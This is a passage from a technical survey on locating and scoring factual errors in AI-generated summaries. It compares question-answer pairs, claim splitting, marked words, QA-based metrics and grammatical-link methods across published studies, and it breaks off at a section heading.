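In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) measured how much such context affects verdicts. They had a language model write two versions of each claim in a set of biographies, one short and one with names and other context added. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters then checked both versions against Wikipedia. Adding context changed about 16% of the verdicts from unsupported to supported and about 3% in the other direction. Nearly half of the changes to supported involved replacing a pronoun. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged supported once "She" became "Susan Sarandon".

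These results suggest that missing context causes more false alarms than missed errors. But Wanner and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human labels, so it is unclear how many of the changes were corrections.

### Supported claims in a false text

No published experiment appears to have tested pairs on summaries that combine real events wrongly. Two experiments have tested claims on similar texts.

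*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies biographies that mix up people with the same name. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia lists two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim is true of one of them, but the biography describes a man who never existed. FActScore still gives the biography 100% because it splits a text into claims and checks each one separately.

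Chiang and Lee collected 500 shared names and asked models to write biographies from retrieved Wikipedia passages. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. Under the FActScore method, a claim counted as supported if the page of anyone with that name supported it. Under the stricter method, a single page had to support all the claims that seemed to be about one person.

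| Model | Any matching page | One page per person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The stricter method reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. The gaps would be much smaller for ordinary biographies, because these names were chosen for being ambiguous.

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) made false texts by changing the order of true events. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and literary texts, had GPT-4o mini list the events, shuffled the list, and had the model write a new story in the shuffled order. In the easiest versions, 80% to 90% of event pairs were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15%. Annotators checked 200 of the stories and found that nearly all kept the original events intact.

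An evaluation method should score the original summary higher than the shuffled one. The table shows how well four approaches did this, measured by average area under the ROC curve, where 50% is chance.

| Approach | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 50.5% |
| Best sentence-by-sentence method | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini on the whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini, claims and their order | 65.3% |

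Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which checks each claim, then compares the order of the supported events in the two texts and lowers the score if the order differs. A newer model would probably do better at judging the whole text, but it wouldn't help the claim-by-claim method much, because each claim is supported on its own.

Both experiments show that a text can be false even when each of its parts is supported, but they don't show how often this would happen with pairs. A claim such as "Anna sued Dora" keeps both participants together, so checking whole claims would catch the error that checking pairs misses. Judging pairs separately loses the connections within each claim as well as those between claims.

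### Showing the judge the whole summary

The simplest fix is to add the summary to the judge's prompt, so that the language model has the same information as the crowd workers and can work out what "she" refers to.

This doesn't solve the Anna problem unless the instructions also change. If "someone" can still be anybody, both pairs about the lawsuit still pass. If "someone" has to be the person in the summary, both pairs fail. But the same rule would also make both pairs fail when PSG replaces Real Madrid, so the reader could no longer tell that only the winner is wrong.

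Wanner and colleagues tested a similar repair for claims. They showed the judge the longer version of each claim as context but asked it to verify only the short one. Compared with showing the short claim alone, this changed 16.5% of verdicts to supported and only 0.5% to unsupported. Catching an error like "Anna sued Dora" would require changing the verdict to unsupported, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that added context alone would catch such errors.

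One advantage of the arrangement over checking the longer claims directly is that the judge can still accept a short claim when the context added to it is wrong. In one case, the added context gave Fuerza Guerrera, a Mexican wrestler, the real name of a different wrestler. The longer claim failed, but the judge accepted the short claim that he began his wrestling career.

### Naming the participants

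Another fix is to replace placeholders such as "someone" with names. *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (2023) explains how a program can use the grammar of the questions to match each "someone" with the answer to another question. *Asking It All* (Pyatkin, Roit and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in a model that writes a general question about a role and then rewrites it to fit the passage. The pairs about the lawsuit would become "Who sued Dora? Anna" and "Who did Anna sue? Dora", and the article supports neither.

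When names replace the placeholders, each pair has the same meaning as the whole statement, so an error in one participant affects all the pairs. Suppose a summary reads "Mary bought a book yesterday", but in the source she bought a newspaper. All three pairs fail with names, whereas with placeholders only the pair about the book fails, which identifies the error.

### Resolving pronouns before parsing

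A program can replace "She" with "Anna" before the parser runs. This adds no new statement as long as the program inserts only the correct person's name. If it inserts the wrong name, the judge will check a statement that isn't in the summary.

Sometimes a name isn't specific enough, as with Dick Hanley. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, had GPT-4 Turbo decide whether a name was ambiguous and, if so, add a short description such as "the Swedish footballer". They compared this with two other rewriting methods on 726 claims from the shared-name biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and any support came from the right person's page.

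| Form of the claim | Correct, all claims | Correct, unsupported claims | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 words |
| Simple rewriting prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 words |
| More restrictive prompt (SAFE) | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 words |
| Description only if the name is ambiguous | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 words |

All three kinds of rewriting helped, but even the best caught fewer than 40% of the unsupported claims. Judging from the figures, only about 115 of the claims were unsupported, so small differences in that column mean little.

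Longer claims also make errors harder to locate. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, "The album was released in 2018" becomes a claim that also describes the album as a compilation. If the source confirms the date but not the description, the whole claim fails. In their test with artificial sources, 1.7% of claims had this problem with the restrictive prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. In a question-answer pair, an added description would become part of an answer and could make an otherwise correct pair fail, so inserting a bare name where possible would limit the problem.

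### Checking the whole sentence as well

A judge can also check the complete sentence after checking its pairs. "Anna sued Dora" would then fail even though both pairs pass. The complete sentence also keeps negation and qualifiers such as "reportedly" and "police say". With an average of 6.3 pairs per sentence, this extra check would increase the number of judgments by about 16%. A program would still have to resolve pronouns that refer to earlier sentences.

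*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a related fix for fact-checking. Its system divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and retrieves evidence for each part. It then rescores the evidence against the full claim, which restores the context without rewriting the parts.

If every pair passes but the sentence fails, the reader learns that something is wrong but not where. The participants may not belong together, the parser may have missed a relation, or the judge may have made a mistake. In the Anna example, the error has no single location, because an editor could correct the sentence by changing either Dora to Ben or Anna to Carl.

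If a pair fails but its sentence passes, the likely cause is a parser error, a judging error, or a pair that doesn't follow from its sentence, which can happen with negation and attribution. A program could send these cases to a person instead of showing the pair as an error.

### Matching each predicate to one event

Another repair would adapt the stricter scoring method of Chiang and Lee, in which the judge chooses one Wikipedia page for each person. With pairs, the judge would choose one event in the source for each predicate and check all the predicate's pairs against that event. Apparently nobody has tried this. If the judge chose Anna's lawsuit against Ben, "Who sued someone? Anna" would pass and "Who did someone sue? Dora" would fail. The reader would see the specific error, and the questions could keep their placeholders.

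The result would depend on choosing the right event, and the choice could be arbitrary, since Carl's lawsuit matches the summary equally well. The automatic version for biographies was also too lenient. It gave Llama 86.4%, while human annotators gave it 78.4%, although it counted the people described in each biography almost as well as they did.

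## Locating and scoring errors compared with whole-sentence judgments

A sentence with one wrong relation out of twelve gets the same whole-sentence verdict as a sentence with twelve wrong relations. To tell such cases apart, Cattan and colleagues combine the labels of the pairs into a score for the whole text:

score = supported pairs / all pairs

Cattan and colleagues list 12 question-answer pairs for the Welsh summary. Seven are supported, so the score is 7/12, or 58%. Two of the questions have two answers each, and counting every answer separately would give 9/14, or 64%. They also left out a few pairs to save space, and the list has none about "adjourned". A pair such as "What has been adjourned? An inquest" would be unsupported because the inquest is still to come, and including it would lower the score to 7/13, or 54%.

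The score, unlike a whole-sentence verdict, rises as an editor corrects the summary. Changing "has been opened" to "will be opened" raises it to 8/12, or 67%. If the editor then corrects the statement of what the examination failed to establish, the score reaches 11/12, or 92%.

### How often a predicate is partly right

In the benchmark, 27% of predicates (verbs and event nouns) had both supported and unsupported question-answer pairs. Even a separate verdict on each predicate would have hidden this mix. The pairs for each of the other 73% all passed or all failed, so one verdict per predicate would have been enough.

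Zhang and colleagues found a similar figure when they compared models' summaries with human-written ones. In 21% of cases, the model's summary contained some but not all of a predicate's question-answer pairs. That test measured missing rather than unsupported content, but it also suggests that texts often get part of an event right.

Labeling errors may account for some of the 27%. If a predicate has three supported pairs and the workers mislabel one, the predicate looks partly wrong. But a predicate with only one pair can never count as mixed, which lowers the figure.

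The share of sentences that are partly right could be quite different from the share of predicates that are. A sentence may describe a death correctly and an arrest incorrectly, which makes it partly right even though each predicate is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Cattan and colleagues don't report a figure for sentences.

### Agreement between annotators

Cattan and colleagues measured how consistently the three workers labeled the pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

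kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the question-answer pairs, kappa was 0.72 on news summaries and 0.67 on search answers. For biographies, it is 0.78 in a table in the paper and 0.79 in the text.

Cattan and colleagues compare these figures with the kappa of 0.58 that Pagnoni and colleagues reported for whole sentences. In that study, three crowd workers judged each of 4,942 sentences from news summaries, and 91% of their labels matched the majority. This implies any two workers agreed on about 82% of the sentences. A kappa of 0.58 then implies chance agreement of about 57%, since (0.82 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) is 0.58.

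The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies used different texts, workers and training. Cattan and colleagues had also removed faulty pairs beforehand. Their two-step procedure could make agreement look higher because two workers who both marked an invented name as "not covered" automatically agreed on every pair with that name as its answer.

Agreement on pairs also differs from agreement on sentences. If two workers agree on 90% of pairs and their disagreements fall at random, they will agree on every pair in a six-pair sentence only about 53% of the time. A fairer comparison would convert each worker's pair labels into a sentence verdict, then compare agreement on those verdicts with agreement among people who judged the same sentences directly.

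There are still good reasons to expect pairs to help. A worker who judges one relation at a time doesn't have to decide how serious an error must be before the sentence fails, or where an error begins and ends. Setting those boundaries is difficult for programs too. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested programs that mark unsupported passages, and many of their apparent mistakes were disagreements with the human annotators about boundaries. With pairs, the parser has already set the boundaries, though possibly in the wrong places.

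*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared broad and narrow judgments of the same 120 summaries, each about 200 words long, of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Annotators gave each summary an overall rating for faithfulness. They also labeled its clauses one by one, and the share of supported clauses served as a second score. The table shows how much annotators' scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

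| Summaries | Overall rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Clause-by-clause scores were more consistent in every group, partly because an average of many labels varies less than a single rating. Two annotators who each reject a different clause out of 20 both give a score of 95%, although they disagree about where the error is. The experiment therefore supports using small units for scoring more than for locating errors.

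Krishna and colleagues expect less benefit for one-sentence news summaries, which contain only two or three clauses. Question-answer pairs divide such sentences further, into about nine parts on average in the benchmark, but nobody has run the same experiment with them.

### Summaries that earlier annotators had passed

The 74 news summaries in the benchmark came from a collection in which other annotators had already marked unsupported words. Cattan and colleagues compared the two sets of annotations. Ten summaries had no unsupported content in either set. Another ten had at least one unsupported question-answer pair, but the earlier annotators had marked no words in them. By subtraction, both sets identified unsupported content in the remaining 54.

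Cattan and colleagues re-examined the ten summaries on which the annotations differed. Seven contained unsupported content, two were debatable, and the workers had wrongly flagged one. One of the seven says that the United States has suspended its participation in talks with Russia "to try to broker a cessation ...". According to the source, the talks were meant to sustain a cessation that already existed.

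For this error, Cattan and colleagues cite the pair "Why has someone suspended something? To try to broker a cessation of hostilities in ...". But on the natural reading of the summary, brokering a cessation was the purpose of the talks, not the reason for suspending them, so the pair would probably have failed even if the summary had said "sustain". The workers were right that the summary had a fault, but a reader who relied on this pair would look for the wrong fault.

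Seven out of ten is encouraging because people had missed these errors. But the sample is tiny, and the researchers who proposed the method apparently decided which side was right. The earlier annotators had also marked words rather than judging whole sentences, so the result doesn't show how many errors a careful whole-sentence judge would have missed.

More judgments per sentence also create more chances for a false alarm. If workers wrongly reject 2% of supported pairs, a faultless summary with nine pairs has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm. In this sample, the workers passed ten faultless summaries and flagged one, or three if the debatable ones were also faultless.

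### Comparison with people's preferences

To test the score, Cattan and colleagues showed annotators two summaries of the same article and asked which was more consistent with it. The annotators answered on a five-point scale, from one summary being much more consistent to the other being much more consistent. If the score works, the difference between the two summaries' scores should follow these answers:

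difference = score of summary 1 − score of summary 2

For 37 pairs of news summaries, the Spearman correlation between the differences and the answers was 0.73, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85.

Those scores came from the workers' labels. When GPT-4o labeled the pairs instead, the correlation fell to 0.54, which suggests that ranking summaries automatically would be less reliable. Using a parser without a human filter would probably lower the correlation further.

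Cattan and colleagues also compared 16 pairs of biographies. The score from the workers' labels had a correlation of 0.71, but the sample was too small to show that any method tested was better than another. The correlation with GPT-4o's labels was not statistically significant.

The test has no whole-sentence baseline, but one would have been of limited use. Only 10 of the 74 summaries had no unsupported pairs. If a summary passed only when all its pairs were supported, at most 10 of the 37 comparisons could have involved one summary that passed and one that failed. The other 27 or more would have been ties. The score therefore has a clear advantage when most summaries contain errors, as they often did with older systems. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of one-sentence summaries from the models they tested. With newer models, more summaries would pass, and a pass-or-fail verdict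 would separate more of them.

The human judgments also have limits, because the annotators gave overall impressions and may have missed local errors. A score that caught more errors than the annotators noticed could therefore correlate less with their judgments. Cattan and colleagues also don't say whether the people who compared the summaries had labeled the summaries' question-answer pairs. If they had, the two measurements would not be independent.

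### One mistake, several pairs

A summary can have more unsupported pairs than errors. In the Welsh summary, one mistake, about what the examination failed to establish, accounts for three of the five unsupported pairs. If it were the only mistake, the summary would score 9/12, or 75%. If the false cause of death were the only mistake, the score would be 11/12, or 92%, although most readers would probably consider that mistake at least as serious as the first.

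The difference comes from the wording. A model could have written "a post-mortem did not show how he got the illness", which means nearly the same. The parser would probably generate two question-answer pairs about "show" instead of seven about "examination", "failed" and "establish", and only one of the two would fail. If the rest of the summary were correct, the score would be 6/7, or 86%, instead of 75%.

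Supported relations can also count more than once. Zhang and colleagues found that about 10% of their data contained repeated pairs, in which annotators had worded the same question and answer differently for one predicate. They removed the repeats by hand. Length also affects the score, since one unsupported pair among five gives 80%, but one among twenty gives 95%. A model can therefore raise its score by adding statements that are easy to get right. Reporting the number of unsupported pairs next to the percentage would make this visible.

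All pairs have the same weight, so "When was someone examined? Post-mortem" counts as much as the pair about the cause of death. Pagnoni and colleagues note that some factual errors are more important than others, which suggests giving important pairs more weight. Krishna and colleagues discuss weighting clauses by importance. In summaries of medical studies, for instance, details such as the treatment and the outcome could count for more. Another method gives more weight to content that appears in several human-written summaries of the same source, but most sources don't have several summaries. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a consistent definition of importance is hard to find, partly because it depends on the reader.

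Equal weights may be good enough for comparing systems. In the *LongEval* experiment, clause scores with equal weights ranked the systems in the same order as the overall ratings. This is weak evidence, because each type of text had only three sets of summaries to rank, including the human-written ones. It also doesn't show whether an individual summary's score reflects how misleading that summary is.

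Someone who only needs a score can also save work by checking only a sample. When Krishna and colleagues used labels for a random half of the clauses, the ranking of the summaries stayed close to the ranking from all the clauses (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). Sampling half of the relations would not work for locating errors, because the other half would go unchecked.

### Grouping flags by shared answer

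A program could reduce the repetition by grouping unsupported pairs that have the same answer. In the Welsh summary, the pairs about "failed" and "examination" share the answer "to establish how he got the illness", while the pair about "establish" has the answer "how he got the illness". If the program also matched an answer to a longer one that contains it, all three pairs would form one group, and the reader would see three flags for the three mistakes.

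The same grouping would work for answers that the workers marked as "not covered". A display could show each such answer once, as an invented person or thing, and list the affected pairs underneath.

This only partly solves the problem, because separate mistakes can share an answer. If a summary wrongly says that Anna sued Ben and fired Carl, "Who sued someone? Anna" and "Who fired someone? Anna" may both fail, and the program would merge two mistakes into one. A wrong predicate can instead make one mistake look like several. If a summary says that the FDA rejected a vaccine in 2019 when the agency approved it, the pairs about who rejected something, what they rejected and when can all fail. Because the three answers differ, the program would count one wrong verb as three mistakes. Grouping pairs by predicate when all the pairs for that predicate fail would handle this case.

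Grouping is also safer for display than for scoring, because a score based on groups would require grouping the supported pairs as well. The rule about longer answers would then connect "a man" with "an inquest into the death of a man", which are different things. No published study appears to have tested either kind of grouping.

### Whether readers find or fix errors faster

None of the experiments with question-answer pairs measured whether readers find or correct errors faster than with sentence verdicts, and no such study appears to exist. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest in *U-Lens*, asking 18 people to check AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Each person could check only five items per text and used two interfaces. One labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, marked doubtful words, sentences, passages and connections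 between statements.

People finished in 22.3 minutes on average with U-Lens and 28.8 minutes with sentence labels. With U-Lens, they also wasted fewer of their five checks on correct content (0.13 compared with 1.75). Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Nine participants said U-Lens helped them see which part of a sentence might be wrong. But the interface also ranked the doubtful items, explained each one and suggested how to check it, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from showing the precise location. In interviews, many participants attributed much of the benefit to the ranking. The texts also weren't summaries, and U-Lens chose most of its items using signals recorded while the model generated the text, without comparing the text with a source.

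Other studies asked people for their opinions. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company different ways of marking errors in one short answer about Beyoncé's films. The employees liked colour-coded phrases best and said these made the answer easier to check than no marking. They also trusted the system more, although about half of the answer was wrong. The two experiments in *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) had similar results. Neither study measured whether people found more errors.

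Evidence on correcting errors comes from translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional translators edit machine translations that had likely errors highlighted in several ways. The usefulness of the highlights depended on the subject, the language and the translator's speed. Highlights made by people had only a modest advantage over automatic ones, so more accurate highlights may not make much difference to an editor's work.

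A direct test would give two groups the same summaries and sources, with flags based on the same labels. One group would see which sentences failed, and the other which question-answer pairs failed. Researchers could compare the time each group took, the errors it corrected and the correct content it changed by mistake.

They should also count errors in unflagged text. Six participants in the study by Mei and colleagues worried that the marks broke up their reading or drew attention away from everything else, and one said they would never check an unmarked sentence. The risk could be greater with question-answer pairs, because a relation can go unflagged if the parser never generated a question about it. A flag on the whole sentence at least gives the reader a reason to check all of it.

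## Other ways to divide a summary

Researchers had other ways of locating errors before QASemConsistency. They marked words, answered questions written from the summary, split the summary into short claims, or broke it into the relations of a formal grammar. Nearly all of these systems date from before 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so their accuracy figures are mostly history. Their typical failures are still instructive, because they come largely from the unit each method checks. (Newer language models can also name errors directly, without dividing the summary.)

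### Marked words

An annotator can highlight the words that the source doesn't support. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) collected 600 summaries marked this way, and Cattan and colleagues took their 74 news summaries from it. Two annotators with long experience judging summaries marked intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and "world knowledge", which is material the article lacks but Wikipedia confirms.

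Marking works well for an invented name. One model wrote about "Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The annotators marked "Manchester City" as an extrinsic error and "Wayne" as world knowledge, so an editor knows which words to check.

Highlighting works less well for a wrong relation, because a phrase can be right in one role and wrong in another. In the Welsh summary, the annotators marked "how he got the illness". This phrase is right about what the man got and wrong only as the answer to what the examination failed to establish. A highlight can't show this difference, but question-answer pairs can, because "got" and "establish" have separate pairs.

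Annotators also have to decide where each mark begins and ends. In the inquest example, they could reasonably mark "has", "has been opened" or the whole statement. Cao and Wang report a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.35 on one-sentence news summaries and 0.45 on longer ones, although the annotators discussed their disagreements after every 50 samples. The crowd workers reached 0.72 on summaries from the same collection when judging pairs, whose boundaries the parser had already set.

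Scores based on marked words also match people's preferences poorly. Cattan and colleagues compared scores with people's preferences between two summaries and found a correlation of 0.11 for marked words, against 0.73 for question-answer pairs. One likely reason is that the number of marked words depends on the length of the faulty phrase. For example, "how he got the illness" has five words, while an editor can correct the tense of "has been opened" by changing two.

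### Questions answered from the source

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published several metrics that also use questions and answers, including QAGS, Q2, QuestEval and QAFactEval. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, in *Q2*, describe a typical one, which they built to check chatbot replies against a source such as Wikipedia. It works in four steps:

1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the reply.
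2. For each phrase, a model writes a question that the phrase answers. "Coffee is very acidic" gives "What is very acidic?"
3. A second model looks for an answer to that question in the source, without seeing the original phrase.
4. The metric compares the two answers, using an entailment model if the wording differs.

Q2 also filters out bad questions. The second model answers each question from the reply itself, and the program discards the question if the answer isn't the original phrase.

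The approach was competitive in its time at judging whole replies. Q2 correctly classified 77.3% of an annotated set of replies, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model that judged each reply without dividing it. Locating an error is harder, as the Welsh summary shows. The table gives the questions that Cattan and colleagues obtained from Q2, with the first shortened.

| Question | Answer in the summary | Result |
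|---|---|---|
| What has been opened and adjourned into the death of a man...? | An inquest | Accepted |
| Who died of measles? | A man | Rejected |
| What was the cause of death of a man? | Measles | Rejected |
| What failed to establish how he contracted measles? | A post-mortem examination | Rejected |
| A post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got what? | The illness | Rejected |

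The question for the one accepted answer contains two mistakes: it ends "who died of measles", and it implies that the inquest is already open. Three of the four rejected answers contain no error themselves, but each of their questions does. Only "measles" is a wrong answer to a question without errors. A reader who followed these results would check the wrong phrases and overlook the inquest.

In QASemConsistency, by contrast, the judge is given the question and answer together and doesn't have to find an answer in the source, so it doesn't matter if the question has several answers.

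### Why these metrics locate errors poorly

In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested whether QuestEval and QAFactEval can find which part of a summary is wrong. They used the *CLIFF* summaries and a second collection with marked words, setting thresholds on half of each collection and testing on the remaining 346 summaries. They counted a name or noun phrase as wrong if it contained any marked word. The test ignored words outside names and noun phrases, which favoured the metrics, because about a quarter of the marked words were verbs, prepositions and other words that the metrics never check.

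The metrics had two competitors. One was a trivial word-matching program that accepts a noun, adjective, number or pronoun if the same word appears anywhere in the article. The other was DAE, a model that judges the grammatical links between words. (Two of the three researchers had developed DAE.)

Word matching located errors better than either metric on every set of summaries. Part of the reason was QAFactEval's filter, which left about 30% of phrases without a question, so they counted as correct by default. Kamoi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only phrases that both metrics had checked. The table shows F1 scores multiplied by 100.

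| Method | Second collection, one-sentence summaries | *CLIFF*, longer summaries | *CLIFF*, one-sentence summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 30 | 27 | 64 |
| DAE | 32 | 20 | 78 |
| QuestEval | 19 | 6 | 45 |
| QAFactEval | 21 | 13 | 49 |

Word matching still outperformed both metrics, although its lead over QAFactEval in the first column was not statistically significant. It did well because extrinsic errors were common, and invented names and numbers usually don't occur in the article. It would miss most intrinsic errors, but a metric that can't outperform it even on extrinsic errors, which are easier to find, isn't much use for localization.

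The same two metrics had outperformed both competitors at evaluating whole summaries in the second collection, so a metric can be right about a summary as a whole while marking the wrong phrase as unsupported.

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the problem to errors copied from the summary into the questions. In one example, a model's summary says that somebody has collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The article mentions the labels but not the 15 years. The metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't answer it, so the metric wrongly rejects "matchbox labels", and would do so even with a perfect answering model.

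For the unfaithful one-sentence summaries in *CLIFF*, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions contained an extrinsic error from the summary, and another 6.0% contained only intrinsic errors. The figures for QuestEval, whose questions are about a third shorter, were 44.8% and 3.6%.

The effect of copied errors varied a good deal, however. In the second collection, QAFactEval accepted 29.3% of the correct phrases when the question had no copied error and 7.7% when it had copied an extrinsic one. In the one-sentence *CLIFF* summaries, the corresponding figures were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 63.8%. Copied errors therefore explain some of the failures, but apparently not many of QAFactEval's failures on the *CLIFF* summaries, where copied errors were most frequent.

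### Long and short questions

Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the summary, but they can be too vague. Suppose a summary correctly reports heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, and the article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary but several possible answers in the article. If the answering model returns Norfolk and Lincolnshire, the metric marks Cambridgeshire as unsupported. A longer question could single out Cambridgeshire, but each added detail might be false.

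Kamoi and colleagues checked whether people could find a better balance. They wrote 2,186 questions by hand for phrases in 150 summaries, in short, intermediate and long versions. For the phrase "a new hospital", the shortest question was "What does the plan propose to build?", and the longest added that the government had given the plan a £3m boost. They then had QAFactEval answer these questions instead of its own.

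None of the three lengths located errors better than the automatic questions. The researchers got significantly better results when they used the correct labels to pick the best question for each phrase afterwards. So a good question exists for most phrases, but choosing it requires knowing where the errors are, which is what the metric is supposed to detect. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that stronger models for writing or answering questions won't fix the approach, and recommend entailment models instead.

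QASemConsistency is in line with that advice. Its questions also leave out details, but a vague question is less of a problem when the judge can see the proposed answer. Someone who reads "Where was there heavy rain? Cambridgeshire" only has to decide whether it rained heavily there.

No one has published results for the pairs on the test that Kamoi and colleagues designed. The only direct comparison uses people's preferences. Cattan and colleagues found that Q2's correlation with those preferences was 0.2 on the 37 comparisons of news summaries and 0.81 on the 16 comparisons of biographies. The pairs reached 0.71 on the biographies, but there are too few texts for that difference to mean anything.

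### Free-text claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) divides a text into claims, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. In the study, which used biographies, a language model drafted the claims, people corrected them, and other people compared them with Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported claims in 40% of its sentences, so checking the parts of a sentence separately is useful even if the parts aren't question-answer pairs.

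Cattan and colleagues had GPT-4o split the Welsh summary according to the *FActScore* instructions, and labeled the claims themselves.

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An inquest into the death of a man has been opened. | Unsupported | It will open on Tuesday |
| The man died of measles. | Unsupported | The cause is unknown |
| A post-mortem examination was conducted. | Supported | The article reports its outcome |
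| The post-mortem examination failed to establish how he got measles. | Unsupported | It failed to establish the cause of death |
| The inquest has been adjourned. | Unsupported | It has not begun |

"The man died of measles" combines a supported relation with an unsupported one. If the whole sentence is marked unsupported, a reader can't tell whether the man died of something else or didn't die at all. Question-answer pairs separate the death from its cause.

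The claims are better than the pairs in other respects. The mistake about the examination produces one unsupported claim but three unsupported pairs, and the claim is easier to read than any of the pairs. A claim also keeps the participants of an event together, which a pair does not, and it can state any kind of fact, including the colour of John's car.

The weak point is that claims have no fixed size. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, still defines claims as short statements with a single piece of information. "The man died" fits that definition, but GPT-4o evidently treated "The man died of measles" as a single piece too. This choice affects the score. The Welsh summary has one supported claim out of five, or 20%, but if GPT-4o had also written "The man died" as a separate claim, the score would have been two out of six, or 33%. Scoring the question-answer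 pairs instead gives 58%. Cattan and colleagues count an average of 4.1 claims per sentence with *FActScore* and 6.3 pairs with their own method.

A claim doesn't have to use the summary's own words either. The summary says "the illness" where the fourth claim says "measles". That substitution is harmless, but a program has to work out which words the claim came from before it can highlight the error, whereas the answer in a pair is already a phrase from the summary.

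Ordinary readers can judge claims at least as consistently as pairs. Min and colleagues had two freelancers label each claim in a tenth of their data. The freelancers agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT's biographies, 90% for ChatGPT's and 88% for those by the search service Perplexity. If the labels in that tenth were mixed as in the full data, these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. Workers who judged pairs from the same collection of biographies had a kappa of 0.78. Small units with clear boundaries seem to help annotators agree, whether or not they are question-answer pairs.

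### Grammatical links

Some earlier methods use units about as small as the question-answer pairs, but describe them in linguists' notation. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) introduced DAE, which checks dependency arcs, the labeled grammatical links between two words, such as "died" and "measles". For each arc in the summary, a model predicts whether the source supports the relation the arc expresses.

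In principle, this could isolate the false cause of death just as a pair does. The original paper shows localization only through examples, in which DAE catches a model attaching the wrong subject or object to a verb. DAE was less reliable when a summary replaced a word with a synonym, and the arcs don't record negation or quantities. Kamoi and colleagues measured localization and found DAE well ahead on the one-sentence *CLIFF* summaries. They used a later version trained on human annotations of other one-sentence news summaries, which probably helped it there. On the longer summaries, it did worse than word matching.

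Goyal and Durrett give three reasons for not asking people to label arcs. Entailment is partly subjective. An arc may have no clear answer if too much of its context has changed. Annotators would also have to know what the grammatical labels mean and consider one arc apart from the rest of the sentence. Plain questions remove the need to know the labels, but the first two difficulties also apply to question-answer pairs, as the doubtful cases with negation and placeholders show.

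The researchers had no human labels to train on, so they created training data automatically. A model wrote ten paraphrases of each sentence, and they counted links that appeared only in the worst paraphrases as errors. These labels matched the researchers' own in 82% of cases, so a fair number of the training labels were wrong.

### Meaning graphs

*FactGraph* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns both the summary and the most relevant sentences of the source into graphs in Abstract Meaning Representation, the notation used to check the noun questions. In the paper's example, the article reports that Donald Trump has considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but the summary reports that he will fire Mueller. The summary's graph has no "consider" node, which reveals the error. This error would be awkward to highlight because the problem is a missing word.

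One version of FactGraph labels every link in the summary's graph. It reached a balanced accuracy of 81.1% on one-sentence summaries, against 78.7% for DAE. These scores are for whole sentences, which counted as wrong if any of their links did, so they don't show whether the model identified the right link. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate localization with an example about a missing woman. Both methods detect an invented "six years", but DAE also rejects the correct statement that police appealed for help in tracing her, while FactGraph accepts it.

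In the training data, a link counted as wrong if the word at either end belonged to a marked phrase, so a correct link could be labeled as an error. If the Welsh summary were in the training data with "how he got the illness" marked, the link between "got" and "illness" would count as an error, although the man did get the illness. The graphs also leave out tense, so "has been opened" and "will be opened" look the same. FactGraph uses the text alongside the graphs, which can make up for this.

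Annotators would have to learn the notation to judge such links by hand, and Cattan and colleagues point out that researchers have applied DAE and FactGraph only automatically.

### Role tuples and triples

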